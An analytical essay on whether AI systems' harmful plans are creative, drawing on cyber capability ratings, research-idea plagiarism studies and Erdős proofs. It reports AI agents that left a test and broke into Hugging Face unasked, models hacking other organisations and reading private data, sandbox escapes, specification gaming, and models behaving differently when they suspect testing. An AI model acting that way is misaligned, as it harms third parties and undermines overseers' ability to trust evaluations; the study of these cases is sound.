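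Despite the general definition, a model can qualify as Critical without doing anything new. A system meets one of the two conditions for biological threats if it makes a known threat without human help. One condition for cyberattacks requires novel strategies, but the other requires only that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws on a large scale.

OpenAI gave its Critical cyber rating for the first time on 1 September 2026, to GPT-6 Astra. Most of the evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concerns unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, Astra found such flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and made working attacks from them. These results fit the first condition well. They don't show that Astra devised a new strategy, but OpenAI did not need to show that. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as able to develop "new ways to exploit" unknown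 flaws. In one sense this must be true, since nobody can have published a method for attacking an unreported flaw.

In 2025, a critic on the forum LessWrong complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the High cyber threshold was vague and the Critical one "sounds extremely high". OpenAI said that Astra had reached the Critical threshold less than a year and a half after publishing it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework. OpenAI was still using the two levels in November, when it rated another model, GPT-6 Cyber, Critical.

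### What the tests measure

Many tests of cyber skill use flaws that people have already found. In one, Anthropic measured how many of 1,829 published software flaws its models could find again. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%. No answer in such a test can be historically new, and it may not be new to the model either, since the model could have read about the flaw during training.

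OpenAI had the same worry about a test on which Astra scored 100%, so it built another from 20 serious flaws made public only between June and August 2026. During this second test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

These tests come closest to measuring historical novelty when they count the unreported flaws a model finds. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity. The model also helped them develop attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, of which 588 (62%) were previously unknown. Some of these may not be historically new, because an attacker who finds a flaw has good reason to keep it secret.

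Finding a new flaw doesn't make the method new. A burglar who tries every door in a street may find an unlocked one that nobody had noticed, but trying doors is an old method. In Boden's terms this is exploratory creativity, and an AI system that can test millions of possible weaknesses will be very good at it. A flaw found this way is still a real problem for the owner of the vulnerable system.

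Anthropic relies more on people to assess the risk from biological weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, notes this and says the central issue was whether the model could replace or meaningfully speed up expert researchers. The newest automated test of CB-2 that the reviewers knew of was an RNA sequence design task from May 2026. Human trials can measure uplift directly, but participants usually attempt something with a known correct result, as the novices in the eight-week biology trial did.

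A question that examiners can mark against a known answer shows only that a model can reach a solution somebody else already has. This matters when interpreting the few tests that sound closer to measuring novelty, such as "creative biology", which Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 lists among its biological evaluations, alongside expert red-teaming and uplift trials.

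Testers also build simulated computer networks and let a model attack them. A simulation can show how far the model got toward its goal, but not whether its strategy was original or well rehearsed. Human judges could assess this by reading each plan without knowing whether it worked, then saying how much of it they had seen before. They could also check each plan for new combinations of elements, as Lampe and colleagues did with real attacks. Nobody seems to do this routinely as part of a safety rating.

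Assessing whether an AI system's attack plans are new is arguably unnecessary, because an old method harms its victims just as much, and a company deciding whether to release a model mainly wants to know how much damage it could do. OpenAI, however, cares about novelty because new cyber operations are "unpredictable and scarce", so defenders are less likely to be ready for them. If that is right, a success score from a simulated network leaves out part of the danger, because real defenders would stop more of the familiar plans than of the new ones.

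OpenAI also requires a tracked danger to be measurable, but a threat with no precedent is hard to measure, as JASON's scientists had pointed out. Developers partly avoid this problem by testing component skills, such as finding flaws, and inferring the rest. The inference is the weakest step, which is why OpenAI, in its first public statement about Astra, said only that it could not rule out a Critical capability (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

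### Meeting the measure and missing the purpose

The thresholds mostly concern how a model could help someone who wants to cause harm. An AI system can also produce a harmful plan that nobody asked for, for example through specification gaming, in which the system meets the stated measure of success in a way its designers did not intend.

In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a system that had learned to play a boat-racing video game. They wanted it to finish the race quickly, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the course. The system found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It scored about 20% more than human players on average without finishing the race.

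Creative compliance resembles the boat system's behaviour but involves intent. The universities that sold their boilers to avoid VAT understood what the tax was for and looked for a way round it. The boat system tried many actions at random, and training strengthened the ones that earned points, so it needed neither an intention to cheat nor any understanding that the game was a race.

This difference is smaller with current language models, because they can usually explain what a rule is for. If a model correctly explains a rule's purpose and then defeats that purpose, ignorance is no longer a good explanation. But being able to describe the purpose doesn't show that it influenced what the model did, and training may have rewarded the shortcut anyway. A model with a settled intention to cheat would probably show other signs of it, such as looking for another loophole after someone closed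 the first or trying to hide what had happened.

The remedies are similar too. British regulators moved from applying precise rules towards judging the substance of a transaction. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how its models should behave, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the October 2026 version is founded on faithfulness to what people intend instead of literal obedience to instructions. OpenAI admits that its current models don't fully follow it. To train a model to respect intentions, developers also have to score how well it does so, and the model can game that score too.

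### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could attack computer systems. Some of the agents left the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI says that Astra was not involved and that the safeguards on OpenAI's public products at the time would have prevented the attack.

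OpenAI later ran a test based on the July attack to measure a model's tendency to cheat on very difficult or impossible tasks. This suggests that OpenAI sees the attack as a shortcut to a good result. CNA similarly says the case highlighted how advanced models can break rules while pursuing the goals they were given.

On this reading, the attack resembled specification gaming, because the agents pursued a good result and neglected the task. It did not fit creative compliance well, because breaking into another company's computers doesn't meet the letter of any rule. It was more like a student burgling an examination board than one finding a gap in the exam rules. The harm to Hugging Face would be a by-product of the plan, since damaging the company would not have improved the agents' results.

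An agent's written reasoning is limited evidence of its motive, because the reasoning can leave out or misdescribe what produced the behaviour. A test built afterwards can't show why these particular agents acted as they did.

Breaking into a technology company is an old crime, so the attack was probably a known method used in a new place. It is harder to tell whether the plan was new to the agents. They may have repeated something from their training data or put together a plan that did not appear there in that form.

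### Testing for unrequested attacks

In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI placed tempting targets around some very difficult tasks to see whether a model would attack the targets instead of working on the tasks. Without the safeguards used on public products, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

Astra's perfect record may be partly due to how closely the test resembled the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had strengthened Astra's training after that attack and then modelled the test on the same attack. Astra's good behaviour in the test is some evidence that OpenAI fixed the known problem, but weaker evidence that Astra would not attack a different target by a different route.

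Anthropic has the same problem as OpenAI. NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* reports that Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that four of its models had hacked into other organisations' systems. In one case, a model gained administrator access, changed settings and read someone's private information.

Anthropic now measures how often its models leave a sandbox, a closed environment that is meant to contain them. It weakened the sandbox and set more than 1,800 tasks, most of which a model could solve only by getting out. Mythos 5 used material from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2, released in November, in 3.1%. The test measures whether a model crosses a boundary when that is the only way to succeed, which is close to what went wrong in July, but not whether the model found a new way across.

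The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, were more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being tested. A model that behaves well partly because it recognises a test could behave differently in ordinary use, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its models' behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

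## Whether an AI's harmful plan is creative or a recombination

A sceptic could say that the agents that broke into Hugging Face can't have devised anything new, because an AI system only rearranges what people have already written. Stokes and Paul, in *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, trace this objection to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1842 about Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. She thought the machine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

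Lovelace's objection doesn't fit language models well, because their programmers don't write the answers and usually can't predict them. The stronger modern version is that the parts of any plan a language model produces probably came from its training text, since it learns largely by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. A reader who finds the plan original may not know the source, and nobody has read enough to know all the sources.

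### Copying that experts missed

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) found such copying in harmless material. They gave 13 experts a total of 50 AI-written research documents and told them to assume plagiarism and look for the source. Earlier researchers had presented 14 of the documents as examples of what AI could do. The experts scored each document for similarity to earlier work. A 5 meant the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a 4 meant much of it was an uncredited mixture of two or three.

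Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the researchers behind the source papers, who confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents (24%). The figure rises to 36% if it includes cases where they couldn't reach those researchers. The experts considered only two documents completely original. Reviewers in an earlier study had not noticed that one proposal reproduced a 2023 paper's method in new words, using "resonance graph" for what the paper called a "weighted adjacency matrix".

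People who are told to find copying will probably find more of it, and source authors did lower four scores by at least two points. A bigger problem is that the experts never checked human proposals in the same way, so there is no human figure to compare with the 24%. *IdeaTaste* (2026) offers a partial comparison, in which every set of AI proposals on automated research repeated earlier literature less than 1,136 human papers from 2026 did. The human papers included follow-ups by the same research groups, so this doesn't show that the AI proposals were more original, but it is evidence against the view that only AI systems copy.

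### What "merely" would have to mean

Most human inventions are recombinations too. The September 11 plan combined hijacking with suicide attack, and it might well have scored a 4 on Gupta and Pruthi's scale. The scale suits academic publishing, where borrowing without credit is an offence, but a high score wouldn't show that the plan lacked creativity. Anyone who calls an AI system's plan "merely" a recombination therefore needs a further criterion that creative human plans meet and the AI system's plan does not.

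Copied plans are easy to rule out as creative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Maria Kronfeldner's view that a creative idea must be original, meaning that its maker didn't copy it. Newton's calculus was original in this sense because he didn't get it from Leibniz. The "resonance graph" was copied, so it fails this test. A plan that joins parts from a hundred sources in a way none of them did would pass.

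A stricter criterion requires the plan to change the rules of its domain, which Boden calls transformational creativity. This would exclude too much human work, including most creative accounting and probably the September 11 plan. It may not exclude machines either. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that it estimated a human would have chosen about once in 10,000 times. The move obeyed the rules of Go but broke a convention that strong players had long followed. Whether it was transformational depends on whether such conventions count as rules, a question that also came up with Reis's banknotes.

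One could instead require the planner to understand why the plan works. Gaut includes understanding in his account of creativity, along with choice, evaluation and judgment. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get a piano into a third-floor flat, and it suggests hoisting it in through a window. The person then mentions that the building has a large goods lift. If the chatbot switches to the lift, it has at least some grasp of what the hoist was for, but if it still recommends the hoist, it has probably matched the question to a familiar answer.

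A planner who understands why a plan works can adapt it when circumstances change, so understanding is worth looking for. But it doesn't neatly separate people from machines. Fraudsters may have sent implausible e-mails for years because the e-mails brought in money, without knowing why they worked, and a language model can often explain correctly why a plan works. The model may have learned the explanation from someone else's text, but most students learn explanations that way too.

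The last candidate is evaluation, since a creative person usually produces many ideas and keeps the good ones. AI systems can do something similar. The system behind 40 of the documents that Gupta and Pruthi's experts examined was originally set up to generate 4,000 ideas on each topic, discard near-duplicates and rank the rest in a tournament judged by a language model. Only about 5% of the ideas survived the removal of duplicates, and the model was also bad at judging research ideas. People aren't good at picking their own best ideas either. A machine does much better when something outside it can check the result, as when a program runs a piece of code. Nobody can quickly find out whether a swindle would persuade its victims.

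None of these criteria separates human plans from AI plans. The word "merely" seems fair when the system has copied a plan, but when it has combined known parts in a new way that would work, the word only expresses a low opinion of the planner.

### Creativity without an agent

Some critics would accept all this and still deny that the system is creative, because nobody is doing the creating. The psychologist Mark Runco holds that creativity should be judged by the process, not only by the product. Runco (2025), in *Review of: "The Hard Problems of AI"*, calls what AI produces "artificial creativity". He argues that it lacks authenticity because an AI system has no self to express, and lacks intentionality because the system doesn't make mindful choices. He compares AI to a submarine, which moves through water but, in his view, doesn't swim. He also says that AI produces hypotheses only when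 someone prompts it, whereas people find their own problems. That last point is weaker for agents that take steps nobody asked for, though people still set their tasks.

Stokes and Paul likewise argue that real creativity is an expression of agency. In the best-known supporting example, from Gaut, someone walking through a studio knocks over some paints, which spill onto a canvas and make a beautiful, original picture. On this view, the person was not creative, because the picture was an accident. Others require more than agency. Brainard adds curiosity in *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, and Kharkhurin and Corazza (2026) say in *The authenticity gap* that AI lacks the experience behind authentic human creativity.

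James Pearson, who earlier wrote about the value of malevolent creativity, now rejects the view that creativity requires conscious intention. In *Creativity Reconsidered*, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) accept that accidents aren't creative but deny that everything unintended is an accident. They borrow a comparison from the philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan. It is no accident that a guitar tuned to an open chord sounds harmonious when someone strums it, although the guitar intends nothing. Training tunes a neural network in a roughly similar way.

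Pearson and his co-authors think tuning isn't enough for creativity, because a machine could produce one good painting and then break down. They define creativity as an ability to produce new and valuable things repeatedly and not at random. An observer can infer this ability from signs such as repeated success, adapting to obstacles, stating an intention and explaining the work afterwards, though none of them is essential.

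To show that ordinary usage is changing, Pearson and colleagues counted how often the phrase "creative AI" appeared in books and news up to 2022, and found a recent rise. This is weak evidence, as they partly admit, because writers who deny that creative AI exists also use the phrase, and it can just mean AI for designers and musicians. Their account of ability is more persuasive. Alice Helliwell's *Creativity, Agency, and AI* also questions whether the argument from agency rules out AI creativity as simply as it seems to.

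Paul and Stokes also argue that calling someone creative is praise, and that praise makes sense only for someone responsible for what they did. Blame requires a responsible agent too, so the argument still bears on harmful plans, even though people call some attacks creative without admiring the attackers. For such plans, the important part of the agency objection is the question of who is to blame.

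### Whose intent counts?

Malevolent creativity is defined by originality and harmful intent. When one person has a harmful idea and acts on it, both come from that person, but when an AI system is involved, they can come from different sources.

If a user openly asks for a harmful plan, the user supplies the intent, though the system may supply the originality. Pearson and colleagues argue that the people who write prompts and build AI systems can't take credit for the output because they can't foresee it. That is a reasonable argument about credit, but it doesn't extend to malice. Someone who hires an arsonist and lets him choose the method still intends the fire. Likewise, the user's intention makes the act malevolent even if the user contributed nothing original to the plan.

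A user may also hide a harmful purpose from the AI. Reis hid his from Waterlow and Sons, whose printers had the skill his fraud needed but no wish to defraud anybody. Nobody would call the printers malevolent, and a chatbot that answers an innocent-looking question is in much the same position, whether or not machines can have intentions.

The difficult case is when nobody asked for harm. *Addressing the “Why?” in Computational Creativity* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, 2017) points out that creative programs can't explain why they create without eventually referring to their designers' goals. For the agents that attacked Hugging Face, that explanation leads back to a company that wanted to measure their skill and had no wish to hurt Hugging Face.

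Some philosophers say that a system can have intentions without being conscious if it pursues goals. On that view, the agents may have intended the break-in but not the harm, and their plan would be closest to negative, or careless, creativity. Even that label fits awkwardly, because carelessness suggests someone who could have cared. It is clearer to ask whether the plan was new and effective, and separately which people, if any, wanted the harm or should have prevented it.

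### Research ideas before and after the work

The best evidence about whether AI systems produce new ideas comes from harmless fields. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si and colleagues recruited more than 100 language technology researchers. Some wrote ideas, and 79 reviewed ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The reviewers rated the AI ideas significantly more novel than the human ones (5.64 versus 4.84), according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

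The "resonance graph" proposal was one of the four AI ideas that Si's team published as examples. Blind review can remove prejudice against machines, but it doesn't help reviewers recognise a paper they haven't read.

The team then tested what happened when people carried the ideas out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, randomly assigned 43 researchers an idea from a person or from an AI system. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the work and could change details of the experiments but not the central method. Another 58 experts reviewed the results blind. These are the average scores out of 10:

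| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all three measures. The AI ideas also finished slightly lower, but that difference isn't statistically significant when each idea is counted once. The study therefore shows that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas, but not that the human ideas were better.

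Effectiveness ratings unsurprisingly fell once reviewers could see results. The fall in novelty ratings is harder to explain, because testing an idea doesn't change how original it is. Perhaps similarities to earlier work are easier to see in a finished paper, while unfamiliar terms can obscure them in a short proposal. The reviewers were also different people, though that should have affected both groups.

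If harmful plans behave similarly, someone who judges an AI system's plan on paper will tend to overrate both its originality and its chance of working. This inference is uncertain, partly because the ideas came from a 2024 model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and current models may have fewer hidden flaws. Real plotters can also change a plan as much as they like. Bin Laden cut most of Mohammed's original proposal, but the researchers in this study weren't allowed to make such large changes.

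### Open problems in mathematics

Answers are clearer in mathematics than in other fields because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a suitable language. But people can still easily mistake retrieval for discovery. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, whose website listed these problems as "open" if he didn't know of a solution, replied that the model had found solutions already in the literature.

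In January 2026, GPT-5.2 and Harmonic's system Aristotle produced a proof of Erdős problem 728, which a proof checker confirmed. The mathematician Terence Tao described the work as more or less autonomous, although mathematicians had first had to work out what Erdős meant because the original statement of the problem was faulty. Tao also said that nobody had found the result in earlier publications, but that similar results by similar methods existed. The proof checker verified only that the proof is correct, so the claim that the result is new depends on nobody having found an earlier version.

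That distinction matters for Problem 281, which GPT-5.2 Pro solved the same month. Readers soon noticed that the result followed from two theorems already in the literature. The model's proof took a different route, so the proof may be new even though the result was easy to derive from known theorems. An announced proof is unverified until it has passed a proof checker or a careful reading by independent mathematicians, even if the problem is famous.

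These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI systems can only copy. They are consistent with the claim that AI systems recombine, but all mathematics does that, since every proof arranges accepted steps in a new order. The results can't show how well a system would do without a checker. With one, a model can discard a thousand bad proofs and keep the good one, but most harmful plans have to work on people, and their effect on people can't be reliably checked in seconds.

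### What defenders and courts need to know

Defenders need to know whether they are prepared for an AI's harmful plan, which depends on their own knowledge and precautions. They don't need to settle whether a machine can be creative. An old idea can surprise people, as it did on September 11, and a general precaution such as a reinforced cockpit door may stop a plan that no one has thought of before.

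A harmful plan copied from an obscure source can be as dangerous as an invented one. Gupta and Pruthi's tests of plagiarism detectors show how hard such a source can be to find. They had a model disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. When they gave two leading models both the proposal and its source, the models recognised the copying about 89% of the time. When the models first had to find the source with an academic search engine, they succeeded in 51% and 69% of cases. Two other tools, tried on 36 of the proposals, caught none. A security agency could likewise have the right precedent in its files and fail to connect it to a new plan.

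Responsibility depends on what people intended and what they should have foreseen. A person who carries out a copied plan is as guilty as one who invents their own, so originality matters little. People and companies can also be liable for harm they did not intend. The Bank of Portugal sued Waterlow, which Reis had deceived, and in 1932 the House of Lords awarded the Bank about £610,000. A court might similarly hold an AI developer liable for harm that nobody at the company wanted if it finds the company was careless. The system's creativity would make little difference to the claim, except that an unprecedented plan would be harder to foresee.

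### Why direct tests are scarce

To measure how new an AI system's harmful plans are, researchers would have to make it produce some and have experts compare them with known attacks. The highest-scoring plans would be the ones that defenders were least ready for, so a successful study would create the material it was meant to warn about. Gupta and Pruthi published their documents and scores so that anyone could check them, which researchers couldn't responsibly do with attack plans.

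Researchers therefore use substitutes. Theobald and colleagues asked for pranks, and Ceballos, Sweet and Westerberg asked students to imagine taking revenge on a neighbour (*Self-Reports of Past Malevolent Behavior and Narcissism as Predictors of Malevolent Creativity*, 2026). Safeguards can interfere with measurement even on mild tasks. Gupta and Pruthi used GPT-4o to write their deliberately plagiarised proposals because Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused.

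Novelty is difficult to score even for harmless ideas. For *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026), annotators checked 60 AI-generated ideas against 20 abstracts each and found the work extremely strenuous. In one group of 45 ideas, they judged 28 to be new relative to the papers compared. One automated check rejected 27 of those 28, while two others rejected none of the 45, including the 17 that the annotators judged had already been done. Each idea had only one annotator, and experts often disagree about such judgments.

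How novel an AI's plans are rated also depends on how people set the system up. In *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026), human experts rated the novelty of research plans at an average of 4.17 out of 5 for some setups and 2.17 for others. A low score for harmful plans from one setup would therefore be weak evidence that plans from another would score low. The study didn't check for plagiarism, so some of the high scores may reflect well-disguised copying.

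A government laboratory could run a direct test in secret, with cleared experts and a catalogue of past plots, and publish only the scores to avoid spreading the plans. But outside researchers could not then look for sources that the experts had missed. Gupta and Pruthi used that kind of search to find copying in work that earlier reviewers had accepted as new.
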